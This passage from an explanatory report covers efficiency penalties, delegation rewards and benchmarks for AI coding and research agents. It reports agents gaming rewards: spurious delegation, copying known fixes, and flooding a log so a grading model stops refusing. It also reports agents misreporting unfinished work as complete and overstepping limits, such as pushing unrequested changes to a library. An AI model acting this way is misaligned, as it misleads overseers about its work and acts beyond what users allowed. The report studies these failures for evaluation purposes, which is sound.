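Another experiment helps explain why accuracy held up. When the developers made the trained agent submit an answer after its first batch of calls, its scores fell to 61.9 and 51.3. In full runs, the agent made almost no additional searches (2.06 on average, compared with 2.00) and used the extra turns largely to read and check the files it had found. The extra turns raised the two scores by about 9% and 4% in relative terms. At an average of 3.7 turns, the penalty removed only about 1.7% of the reward, so checking was still worthwhile. A penalty of 10% per turn could have trained the agent to stop checking.

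The agent also stopped well short of five searches per turn, although extra searches carried no penalty, so the lack of a penalty does not always lead to unnecessary calls. The search tool returns ten ranked results by default, so a third search may seldom have added anything. The agent had also already learned how to search from another model's examples. Either could explain the difference from Cognition's small models, but nobody has tested this.

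### Kimi K2.5: rewarding delegation

Moonshot AI rewarded parallel work directly when it trained Kimi K2.5, the model from which Cursor made Composer 2. In its Agent Swarm mode, a main agent, the *orchestrator*, divides a task and creates *sub-agents* that work on the parts at the same time. It can run up to 100 of them. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the orchestrator's reward as

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

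The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, the second depends on the share of sub-agents that finish their assigned work, and the last measures how well the swarm did the whole task.

Moonshot added the first term to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator defaults to doing everything itself. An untrained orchestrator divides work badly, so delegating may at first produce worse results than working alone. A reward for success alone would then discourage delegation before the orchestrator learned to do it well.

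Rewarding the use of sub-agents creates the opposite problem, *spurious parallelism*. The orchestrator can earn the reward by creating many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. Moonshot treats this as reward hacking and added the reward for finished subtasks to counter it.

That reward discourages the orchestrator from handing out impossible or badly defined jobs, but the orchestrator could still earn it by handing out trivial ones. The next table uses invented success rates to show how this could go wrong. The weights are those at the start of training, 0.3 for creating sub-agents and 0.2 for finished subtasks.

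| Behaviour | Success early on | Share of subtasks finished | Early reward | Success later | Reward once the weights reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 50% | – | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Divides the task properly | 40% | 80% | 0.86 | 65% | 0.65 |
| Hands out trivial jobs, then works alone | 45% | 100% | 0.95 | 45% | 0.45 |

With these numbers, the two extra terms prevent serial collapse but favour empty delegation over real delegation. Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training, so by the end only success on the task counts and proper division earns the most. If the weights fall too early, the orchestrator may go back to working alone, and if they fall too late, it may have stopped trying to divide tasks properly. Moonshot doesn't publish the weights or the schedule.

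Moonshot rewarded parallelism first because a model needs practice at dividing tasks before doing so helps. SWE-check's developers instead added their reward for speed last.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) makes a similar case for removing the extra terms, because the orchestrator could otherwise keep earning reward by creating unnecessary sub-agents. But it describes the parallel term as a reward for genuine speedup over serial work, while Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", given for creating sub-agents. The difference matters because creating sub-agents needlessly would earn nothing from a reward for speedup. The paper also notes that Moonshot's account lacks the detail about data, optimisation and ablations needed to reproduce the method.

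Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed. A correct final answer does not mean that every sub-agent did well, so rewarding them all for it would also reinforce their mistakes. Fixed sub-agents also can't learn to raise the finish rate by declaring their work finished too soon, although the orchestrator can still raise it by giving them easier jobs.

Moonshot's experience with token budgets is another reason not to apply efficiency pressure throughout training. According to *Kimi K2.5*, models trained under rigid budgets often kept their reasoning short even when a hard problem needed more and they had tokens left. This is direct evidence, though only from the developer's own observation, that learned brevity can carry over to tasks where it does harm. Moonshot therefore alternated between training with and without a budget, and enforced the budget only on problems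 the model already solved often enough. On an earlier model, this cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on scores.

### Counting only the longest branch

Kimi K2.5's training also limited serial work, much as SWE-grep's did. Moonshot chose tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its allowed steps, such as searching many sources or reading a large set of documents, but did not tell the model to work in parallel. It measured the steps in a way that favours delegation:

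$$\text{Critical steps} = \sum_t \left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

The number of critical steps in each stage *t* is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to create three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 in total. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps, the count falls to 16. Splitting the 10-step job instead would leave the count at 31.

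This measure rewards a balanced division of work rather than a large number of sub-agents, but it doesn't discourage waste in the shorter branches. Ten more sub-agents that each repeat a 10-step search would add 100 steps of work without increasing the measured count. Similarly, SWE-grep doesn't penalise duplicate calls within a turn. A cost penalty like SWE-2's would apply to all of this repeated work.

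An outside test shows why the number of sub-agents is a poor measure of speed. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested various models as orchestrators, and Kimi K2.5 had the highest average number of sub-agents running at once. But its speedup over serial execution did not exceed that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash got the largest speedup with a moderate number. Uneven division of work can cause this, so the result does not show that Kimi K2.5 creates sub-agents for no purpose. If one sub-agent works for ten minutes and ten others for one minute each, the eleven finish only twice as fast as they would in sequence, whereas four sub-agents that work for five minutes each finish four times as fast.

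### Time saved and quality

Moonshot reports that on WideSearch, a benchmark that involves gathering many pieces of information from the web, the swarm reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The swarm's speed advantage grew with the target. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew almost fourfold, while the swarm stayed relatively fast.

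In the launch post on Kimi's website, the range of 3 to 4.5 refers to critical steps, which Moonshot translates into a time saving of up to 4.5 times. Steps can differ in length, so the reduction in steps may not match the time saved. The post also mentions an 80% cut in running time in internal evaluations but gives no details of the tasks.

The swarm scored higher as well as finishing faster:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
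|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| BrowseComp (hard questions that require web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| Moonshot's internal swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Parallelism is only one possible reason for these gains. Each sub-agent has its own context and returns only its results, so the orchestrator's context fills up more slowly. When Moonshot let the single agent discard old material from its context, its BrowseComp score rose from 60.6 to 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm's. The swarm could also do more work, since each sub-agent on BrowseComp had up to 100 steps. Moonshot doesn't report how many tokens the two approaches used, so users can't tell how much more they would pay for the swarm's extra speed and accuracy.

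Moonshot's charts show accuracy and parallelism rising together during training, as Cognition's did for SWE-grep. Moonshot reports no ablation of either extra reward term, so it is unknown how much rewarding delegation contributed, as opposed to choosing suitable tasks and limiting critical steps.

None of the swarm results come from software engineering. Moonshot obtained its SWE-bench scores with a small set of tools for editing files and running commands, and none for creating sub-agents. Code is also harder to divide than web research. Two sub-agents can search different websites without conflict, but if one renames a function while another writes new calls to the old name, both can finish their subtasks and the program will still break. Both would earn a reward for finished subtasks, and only a test of the combined program would detect the fault.

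## Stopping early: what users see in deployed agents, and whether length penalties cause it

Moonshot AI noticed that models trained under rigid token budgets kept their reasoning short on hard problems, even when they had tokens left. Some users report that agents similarly stop before finishing a task, although nothing prevents them from continuing. The most detailed account comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He suspects that length penalties are one cause, but he also lists several others. Anthropic, which trained the models he used, has not published enough about their training to settle the question.

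### What Greenblatt saw

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. He once asked it to reproduce a published experiment on language models and try some variations. He told it to be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. It tended to skip the harder parts, where it was hard to tell whether the work was complete.

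Another task was to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. Opus 4.5 wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still called the old ones. The existing tests passed because they tested the old code. In its report, Opus 4.5 called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said that it hadn't.

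Explicit stopping conditions didn't solve the problem. Greenblatt saw agents check the conditions, find that they were not met, and stop anyway. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, the first agent would call it future work or cite time limits that did not exist. He then set up the harness so that an agent could exit only after writing that it had completed a checklist, but agents sometimes wrote this when it was false. When he set a budget, agents used it as another excuse to stop. He mostly contained the problem by splitting the work into smaller tasks and sending a fresh agent to do whatever was missing, but this made the work slower.

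Greenblatt's account is one experienced user's informal observation, and he does not say how many tasks he set or what share of them ended early. His use of agents is unusual, since he leaves them to run unsupervised for long periods on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see the problem much less. He thinks Opus 4.6 leaves fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, but his work changed at about the time he switched models.

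### From a penalty to a habit

In Greenblatt's hypothesis, developers train agents mostly on tasks shorter than the ones he sets. When a training task resembles his, the grader may measure progress late in the task poorly, while each further step adds to the length penalty. The agent then earns more reward by stopping sooner than he would want. Over many tasks, the agent could learn a general tendency to stop that overrides instructions to continue.

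Suppose another hour of work would improve a project by 10 points out of 100 in the user's judgement. If the grader detects only 2 of those points and the penalty for the hour is 3, the extra work lowers the reward by 1 point. Training then discourages the extra hour, even though the user would have wanted it.

A penalty can also seem harmless on the training tasks but be far too large for longer ones. *PACE* (2026), on shortening models' reasoning, derives an upper limit for a penalty per unit of length. If success earns 1, the penalty must be smaller than 1/*L* for a solution of length *L* to be worth finding. With a penalty of 0.005 per step, a success after 100 steps still earns half the reward, so a developer whose tasks take at most 100 steps would notice few problems. On a job that needs 1,000 steps, the total penalty would be five times the reward for success. An agent that had learned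 to weigh the penalty against the reward would give up on the job, and one that had only learned to stop after about 100 steps might too.

Like EAPO, *PACE* lowers the penalty on problems the model often fails. That protects hard problems in the training set, but it doesn't directly affect how the agent treats longer tasks it meets only after training.

The hypothesis explains Greenblatt's observations only if three conditions hold, and no public information shows whether they do. First, Anthropic must have penalised length, time or cost when it trained these models. Second, unfinished runs must sometimes have earned more than thorough ones. That requires either a penalty that also applied to failed runs or a grader that accepted unfinished work, because otherwise a run that skipped anything would have earned nothing. Third, the habit of stopping early must have carried over to longer tasks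 and survived whatever training the models had in following instructions.

A penalty on failed runs favours those that end quickly, as *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on a coding agent for long tasks, also notes. Its main training run had no length penalty. Runs that ended because of certain faults, such as a submission without the required command, earned −1, while runs that reached the limit of 100 turns without a fix earned 0. The paper's point about quick endings is an argument about rewards, and it does not report that an agent learned to quit.

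### Running out of context

An agent may also stop early to avoid reaching the end of its context window. Some training harnesses cut the run off at that point, while others perform *compaction*, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and can lose information. Either way, an agent may score better by finishing early. FrogNano's reward creates this kind of incentive by halving the reward for a correct fix if the run hits a limit before the agent finishes.

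*LexiHorizon* (2026) compared two search agents for web research, one trained with a context budget of 64,000 tokens and the other with 128,000. With the smaller budget, many runs hit the limit, and then responses became much shorter and the number of tool calls fell sharply. The agent gave valid answers less often and did worse on benchmarks. With the larger budget, tool use rose gradually and levelled off. The researchers interpret the drop as premature stopping under context pressure. The experiment varied the context budget, not a length penalty, so it shows that an agent can come to do less work without any change in the penalty.

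Greenblatt's observations partly fit this explanation. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and often finished just before reaching the limit. Opus 4.6 can use a million tokens, and he usually saw it stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000. There is no obvious reason for the stopping point to move with the window if each model had simply learned to stop after a certain number of tokens. But Opus 4.6 usually still had at least 300,000 tokens left, which fits less well. Greenblatt suggests that it may have learned the habit in training with shorter windows. The two models' training probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

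### Chance, loops and incomplete checks

Agents could also stop early without any inclination to stop. An agent can decide at many points that its task is finished, and one such decision ends the run, whereas wrongly continuing only adds some work. If the agent has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each point, 18% of runs with 20 decision points end too soon, and 63% of runs with 100.

Greenblatt doubts that this explains most of what he saw, because the agents stopped despite very firm instructions. He also says he hasn't seen agents be absurdly thorough, which he would expect if their judgement were merely unreliable. But he reports that a long exit checklist made Opus 4.6 spend too much time on unproductive steps, which weakens this second argument.

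Another possibility is that developers trained the agents not to get stuck in loops, and the agents learned to stop whenever their situation resembles one. This would explain why Greenblatt often saw them stop after a period without much progress, but not why an agent would skip part of a task while the rest is going well.

When several agents share a project, one may exaggerate its progress and report that the project is complete. Later agents believe the report even when they find evidence against it. This could prolong a mistake across many runs, but it doesn't explain why a single agent stops early when it has no earlier report to read.

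Incomplete checks may be the strongest alternative to length penalties as an explanation for early stopping. If a training environment's tests miss some requirements, as FrogNano's did, an agent loses no reward by skipping them. Skipping can even help it, because attempting a difficult part risks a visible failure. Greenblatt guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping such parts and not mentioning it. A length penalty would strengthen this incentive, but the incentive can exist without one. Incomplete checks would also explain the exaggerated reports, whereas a length penalty alone gives an agent no reason to describe unfinished work as finished.

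### Measurements of unfinished work

Benchmarks from 2026 confirm that current agents often stop with work left to do. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) tested five models on increasingly large business tasks, such as logistics and finance workflows. Task size was the number of tokens that passed through the tools in a successful reference run. Among failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer, the study counted those that had met less than a quarter of the task's goals and had over half of their tool calls left.

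| Size of task | Share of failed final answers with most work undone and most calls unused |
|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens | 2.4% |
| 256,000 tokens | 15.3% |
| 1 million tokens | 54.0% |

The increase fits nearly all of the explanations above. Larger tasks offer more chances to stop, may be larger than any in training, and involve more compaction, which began at about 200,000 tokens in this harness. An agent that meets less than a quarter of the goals in a million-token task has done work that took the reference run very roughly 250,000 tokens or less, so many of these runs may have ended around the first compaction. That is conjecture, because agents don't use the same number of tokens as the reference run.

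Agents also stop because they don't know how to continue. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work left to do, and 219 reached the action limit. The agent had done no work in only 3% of these early finishes. The researchers conclude that the agents mainly failed to work out how to reach a solution. Many also reported that a case was complete when it wasn't.

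These two benchmarks don't involve repository work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) comes closer, with command-line tasks. Across 17 models, runs averaged 239 steps and 89 minutes, and the best model passed 28.3% of tasks. Many agents ran out of time after making some progress. Others stopped by choice, often because they had not properly checked whether they had finished. Counts of early exits combine agents that wrongly judged a task complete with agents that stopped despite judging it incomplete, although these are different faults.

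The rate also depends heavily on the model. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tested older models on writing whole repositories. It counted a run as stopping early if the agent declared itself finished within 100 turns, which is a rough criterion. Qwen3-Thinking did this in 49% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. GPT-5 did it in 13.4%, but in 84.5% it never declared the task finished.

### Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.8

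People who tried Claude Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it stopped early, among other problems. According to the model's system card, which describes its testing, it often paused to ask unnecessary questions and sometimes told users to go to bed. The card doesn't include counts of these complaints. Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card's alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The resulting review mentioned a prominent internal concern about Opus 4.8 "stopping early and framing this as a principled limitation", along with evidence from inside the model that it may have been aware of taking a shortcut. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

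The card's measurements of related faults show an improvement. Anthropic gave models the record of a flawed coding session, with failures such as missing features or failing tests, and asked them to summarise the work. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. In another test, the model had to trace a value through misleading code instead of guessing from the names. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, while Opus 4.7 got 25% of the problems wrong. But Anthropic cautions that these are simple tests with short contexts, and that such faults are most likely in long ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about the long, unsupervised jobs that Greenblatt describes.

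Anthropic's monitoring also found a case much like Greenblatt's false confirmations. A harness used a language model to grade whether Opus 4.8 could stop, and the grader kept refusing because tests were failing. Opus 4.8 judged the failures unrepresentative and read the script that produced the refusal message. It then filled the record with clean test output to push the failures out of the part the grader could see. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

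In roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what a grader would accept, and its reasoning strayed from what the task asked for. In some of these, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. This supports the idea that incomplete checks can teach an agent to do incomplete work, but it doesn't show that incomplete checks caused the early stopping.

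### Agents that carry on unasked

Other users have seen the opposite behaviour in the same models. Haoxing Du, who works on AI models for weather forecasting, replied to Greenblatt that Opus 4.6 seemed too eager to act. A bot running on Opus 4.6 proposed a plan to her and asked for approval. Du answered that she was busy and said goodbye, and the bot took this as permission to go ahead. A colleague's agent, which he believed was Opus 4.5, found that a software library lacked a feature. Without asking, it copied the library, pushed a change to its main branch and reinstalled it. Du admits that some of her instructions were unclear. She suspects that developers overcorrected in training for early agents' tendency to give up.

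These reports are as informal as Greenblatt's. They don't necessarily conflict, because Du's agents took short, unrequested actions, while Greenblatt's abandoned long jobs. A length penalty would discourage both unrequested actions and further work on a long job, so Du's examples suggest that any such penalty was not the main influence on these agents.

For coding, *Termination Lag* (2026) measures how long agents continue after they have solved a task. The researchers tested the code throughout each run to find when it first passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Agents, including recent models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, often kept working after that point, and some later broke a correct fix. Not all the extra steps were wasteful, since an agent can't see the hidden tests and may need to run its own. But the result shows that agents don't stop too soon on every kind of task.

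The length of the training runs may affect whether an agent gives up too early or persists too long. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents with the shortest training horizon, 4K, gave up too readily, while those with the longest, 16K, persisted too much. On one task, an agent with an 8K horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 steps, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23. The 16K agent's persistence helped when a task required recovery from errors, but on easier tasks the agent sometimes broke a working solution while correcting a minor detail. Eight attempts at a single task are too few to support a firm conclusion, though the researchers found the same trend across their results.

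People also disagree about whether developers should remove an inclination to stop. One reader told Greenblatt that the inclination makes AI systems safer on balance, because a system that gets tired is less dangerous than one that doesn't. Greenblatt was not convinced. He thinks the inclination may slightly hold back work that is hard to check, including much safety research, and he regards it as a sign that the training rewards are flawed. Any protection would also be limited in cases like Du's, because pushing an unwanted change to a shared library takes only a few calls, and an agent can do that long before it would tire of a task.

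### How to separate the explanations

Experiments have tested parts of Greenblatt's hypothesis. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compares training runs on 1.5-billion-parameter models that differ only in the strength of the length penalty. With a strong penalty, training mainly shortened responses and did little to improve the solutions. With weaker penalties, responses were longer, and performance improved and then levelled off. This shows that too strong a penalty can reduce performance, but it doesn't show whether an agent would abandon tasks longer than those it trained on.

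To test whether length penalties cause early stopping, a developer could train the same base model with and without one, using the same tasks, harness and graders, and several random seeds for each version. Both sets of agents would then attempt tasks several times longer than any in training, with clear instructions about when to stop and a grader that checks every part of the task. If the penalty causes early stopping, the agents trained with it should more often stop with work left to do, even when both sets do equally well on tasks of the usual length.

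Agents trained without the length penalty would probably write more, reach the context limit more often, and perhaps learn to stop early for that reason instead. To avoid this, the training context window would have to be large enough that agents rarely filled it, with or without the penalty.

A less capable agent might also stop because it was stuck. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) suggests a way to control for this. In its experiments, agents started partway through a task, from either a complete state or one with a fault they could still repair, which tests the decision to stop separately from the ability to reach that point. An ordinary controller stopped too soon in 40 of 66 runs from the faulty state. A controller that required evidence of completion never did, though this had some drawbacks. The harness can have a large effect on early stopping, so the comparison needs to use the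 same harness for both versions.

The same set-up could test the other explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce early stopping |
|---|---|
| Length penalty | Train without the penalty |
| Context limit | Train with a larger window |
| Chance decisions to stop | Require a second, independent decision before the run ends |
| Training against loops | Remove any penalty for repetition |
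| Misleading write-ups | Hide earlier agents' claims that the work is complete |
| Incomplete checks | Train with graders that check the whole task |

Length penalties and incomplete checks may also cause early stopping together. A developer could test this by training four versions of the agent, one for each combination of penalty or no penalty and complete or incomplete checks. If early stopping is common only in the version with both the penalty and incomplete checks, completing the checks would solve the problem, and the developer could keep the penalty.

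## How developers test whether efficient runs are also good ones

Suppose an agent has to rename a setting in a web application. It edits the code, searches the project for the old name, and corrects a deployment script that still uses it, taking 14 tool calls in total. A second agent skips the search and finishes in six. If the tests never run the deployment script, both agents pass and the second looks more efficient, but its mistake will show up when the application is deployed. A third agent might find the finished change on the web and copy it in four calls.

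Short runs can also be bad ones. In results that Cursor published in July 2026 for its CursorBench benchmark, Kimi K2.5, the open model behind Composer 2, averaged 30 steps per task and scored 31.9%. Only two of the other 35 entries took fewer steps, and none scored lower. Composer 2 averaged 40 steps and scored 52.2%. Because test results and step counts can mislead in these ways, developers also use broader benchmarks, read the runs and compare versions on real users.

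### CursorBench: short requests from real sessions

Cursor takes CursorBench's tasks from its own engineers' sessions. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that a tool traces committed code back to the request that produced it, which gives each task a real prompt and a known solution. This method probably leaves out some of the most relevant failures, because when an agent gives up on a request and nobody finishes the work, there is no committed code to trace.

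The tasks are large and the prompts vague. According to Cursor, the median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks from the SWE-bench family. The median prompt has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one example, an engineer complains that a scoring job reports failure even though later attempts succeeded, and points the agent to the code and the server logs. The fault lies in how a build tool translates one line of the code, but the logs contain unrelated warnings, so an agent that stopped at the first plausible cause would fix the wrong thing.

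A short request can have many valid solutions, so Cursor uses agents as graders. It publishes each model's score next to its average cost, tokens and steps. The table shows some of Cursor's results for version 4.0, which added long problems such as refactoring, investigations and job management.

| Model and effort level | Score | Cost per task | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, max | 57.8% | $13.43 | 218,363 | 185 |
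| Opus 5.5, high | 56.0% | $3.97 | 53,078 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 46.3% | $6.01 | 70,141 | 88 |
| Opus 5.5, low | 43.7% | $1.17 | 15,811 | 28 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 42.3% | $0.32 | 77,057 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 39.6% | $4.70 | 162,565 | 324 |
| Composer 2.5 | 27.7% | $0.68 | 17,347 | 41 |

Publishing the figures together makes some kinds of waste visible. Moving Opus 5.5 from high to max effort more than triples the cost for a gain of 1.8 points, and Cursor warns that such small differences may be noise. Token counts and costs can also rank models differently. Haiku 5.5 uses almost five times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 at low effort, yet costs about a quarter as much.

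Cost is the least reliable guide to how an agent behaves, because it depends on the seller's prices. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a copy of an earlier table, lists Sonnet 5.5 at max effort at $9.67 per task. After a price change, Cursor now lists it at $7.05, with the same number of tokens and steps. Cursor also sets Composer's price, and the faster version of Composer 2.5 costs six times as much per token as the standard one, although Cursor describes the two as equally intelligent.

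### Composer 2.5 on harder tasks

In July 2026, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on version 3.1, at a cost of $0.55 per task, and took 37 steps per task. On version 4.0 it scored less than half that, but used only 14% more tokens and took four more steps. Sonnet 5, the only other model in both tables, used 40% to 60% more tokens on the newer version, depending on the effort level. Sonnet 5's score fell by 24 to 27 points, compared with 35.5 for Composer 2.5.

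An agent that has learned to be brief, and doesn't work much longer when a task needs it, would produce this pattern. If Composer 2.5 learned this, the result is the opposite of what Cursor wanted from Composer 2's penalty curve. But Composer 2.5 may also have failed to recognise which tasks were hard, or lacked the skill to make use of more steps. A comparison with one other model can't distinguish these explanations, and the new version tests different kinds of work as well as longer tasks. Cursor could check how many of the failed runs ended with obvious work left to do.

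### Cursor's tests of behaviour

A correctness score does not show how the agent treated the user along the way, so Cursor also has five smaller evaluations:

- **Intent:** how the model handles ambiguous prompts.
- **Instruction-following:** whether it obeys system prompts, user prompts, project rules and "skills" (stored instructions for particular kinds of work).
- **Eager editing:** whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question.
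- **Code quality:** how good its code and comments are.
- **Interruptions:** how it copes when the user stops it or gives feedback in the middle of a run.

Cursor's researchers choose an important behaviour, collect cases that bring it out and write a rubric for grading them. Some of these evaluations could detect side effects of an efficiency penalty. For example, if a project's rules require a full test run before every commit, an agent that skips it to save a tool call breaks an instruction, even if its code is correct.

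None of the five directly measures whether an agent checks its work without being told to. The results in Composer 2's technical report also cover only CursorBench and two public benchmarks, so readers can't see whether any of these behaviours got worse as the model became more capable.

### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark sets a higher standard for the finished code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for repositories they look after, each spending more than 40 hours per task. A patch has to solve the problem without breaking anything else. The benchmark also grades whether the patch passes the project's build and style checks, includes meaningful tests, changes only what it needs to, and follows the project's conventions.

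The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which would stop a merge in a real review. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and other patches get a weighted score for the criteria they meet. In one task, the agent must send all of a program's warnings through a new helper function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and the old output stream for the remaining lines. The program prints the same text either way, but a later change to the helper could send the two parts to different places, so the patch fails.

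FrontierCode checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they must fail. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. The check is weaker when the task adds a new function, because any test that calls the function will fail on the original code, even if the test barely examines the result. FrontierCode also limits a patch's scope, which catches agents that rewrite unrelated files but not agents that do too little, so other criteria have to catch omissions.

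The most useful safeguard against lazy solutions comes before any model attempts the task. The task's author plays a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch, then closes whatever gaps this reveals. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that FrontierCode accepts far fewer wrong solutions. (Elsewhere in the post they give the same 81% for misclassifications of every kind.)

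Even so, FrontierCode's criteria apply only to the patch, so an agent that tested its work carefully and one that got lucky receive the same score for the same patch. The criteria also don't cover the agent's closing message, so a false claim to have checked everything, like the ones Greenblatt reports, wouldn't lower its score.

The score doesn't account for efficiency either, since Lu and colleagues report each model at its best-performing effort level. They note that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 and judge that it offers the better trade-off between cost and intelligence. But on the 50 hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. A user who has to repair or redo rejected patches might prefer to pay for the extra tokens.

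### Companies that test their own models

Cursor reports Composer's results on a benchmark it built itself, and Cognition compares its SWE models on its own benchmark, FrontierCode. Several people, including Baronio, Pan and Choudhury, worked on both FrontierCode and the SWE models. This doesn't necessarily bias the scores, but if the same idea of good work shapes both the training rewards and the benchmark, both may miss faults that nobody at the company has thought of.

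Outsiders can't easily check these benchmark results. Cognition has no current plans to release FrontierCode's tasks, which helps keep the answers out of training data but also hides the grading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists CursorBench scores but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing is not independent confirmation. LLMReference notes that Cursor disclosed with Grok 4.5's results that the model's training data gave it an advantage. Cursor does publish results that favour its competitors, however, and its own Composer 2.5 ranks 73rd of the 81 entries for CursorBench 4.0.

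Composer 2.5 did better in an outside test by Artificial Analysis (2026), scoring 62 on an index of three coding benchmarks, up from 48 for Composer 2. The leading agent scored 66 and cost $4.10 per task, while Composer 2.5 cost $0.07 in its standard version and $0.44 in its fast one. But nearly all of the improvement came from one benchmark, a hard selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, where the score rose from 12% to 47%. Scores on the other two rose by two and three points. Cursor itself has since shown that Composer 2.5's ordinary score on SWE-Bench Pro is unreliable.

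### Runs that looked up the answer

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. When an agent looks up the fix in the project's history or online, as Robinson described, the tests pass and the result doesn't show where the code came from.

To find out how often this happens, Cursor had an agent audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8 at max effort. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, reports that the auditing agent was given the problem and the whole run, but not whether the run had passed. The agent classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix rather than derived it.

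Cursor then removed the project's later history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain says this is one reason Cursor doesn't treat the standard score as reliable for Composer.

The two results for Opus 4.8 suggest that it could have written a working fix itself on most of the tasks where it retrieved one. If 63% of its successes came from retrieved fixes, those successes account for about 55 points of its original score, but the score fell by only 14 points when access was closed.

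Saving effort is unlikely to be the main reason models copy fixes, although copying could save work and an efficiency penalty might encourage it. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, closing access to existing fixes lowered Opus 4.8's score by about nine points at max effort but only four or five at low, medium and high effort. Cursor also saw more attempts to cheat when it told the model to keep working without stopping. However, these experiments did not vary any training penalty.

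The drop in score measures cheating only approximately, because blocking the internet also blocks legitimate research. The audit's results are also uncertain, because Jain does not report how often human reviewers agreed with the auditing agent.

### What a reader of runs can miss

Poolside, another developer of coding models, found the same problem after a model in training gained about 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend without improving elsewhere (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*). The researchers read the model's runs, closed the route it had used to find solutions, and then found other routes. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

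Some cases were hard to classify. On one task, the agent found a published program that solved a similar problem and used it for inspiration, as a good engineer might. Adams and colleagues are building automated judges for the clearer cases, but they warn that a judge catches only the kinds of cheating its designers already know about, so they also want people and agents to keep reading samples of runs to look for new kinds.

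Skipped work is harder to find than copied work, because an agent that copies a fix leaves a record of its search. If an agent never looks in the deployment script, someone reading the record will notice only if they know that the script exists and that it mattered. Skipping a check also does not produce a sudden jump in the score that would raise suspicion.

Counting specific actions can help developers judge whether efficient runs are also good ones. Kim and colleagues tracked the share of FrogNano's runs that included some verification, and Cognition counted the steps before SWE-2's first edit. Such counts are most informative when developers compare agents trained with and without a penalty, but even then a trivial test can count as verification.

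Reading runs during training also lets the developer fix a faulty task before the model learns much from it. Cursor's monitoring tools caught Composer 2.5 using workarounds on synthetic tasks, but Cursor doesn't say what share of runs the tools flagged or how many workarounds they missed, so readers can't measure how well the tools worked.

### Comparing versions on real users

In September 2026 Cursor claimed that changes to its harness had cut users' token costs by 7% without reducing the agent's quality. The savings came from sending the model less text rather than from training it to do less. In *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs*, Yee describes cutting about two thirds of the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, because newer models no longer needed many of its warnings. Cursor also now loads the full definitions of rarely used tools only on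 demand, since the agent needed most of them in fewer than 20% of conversations.

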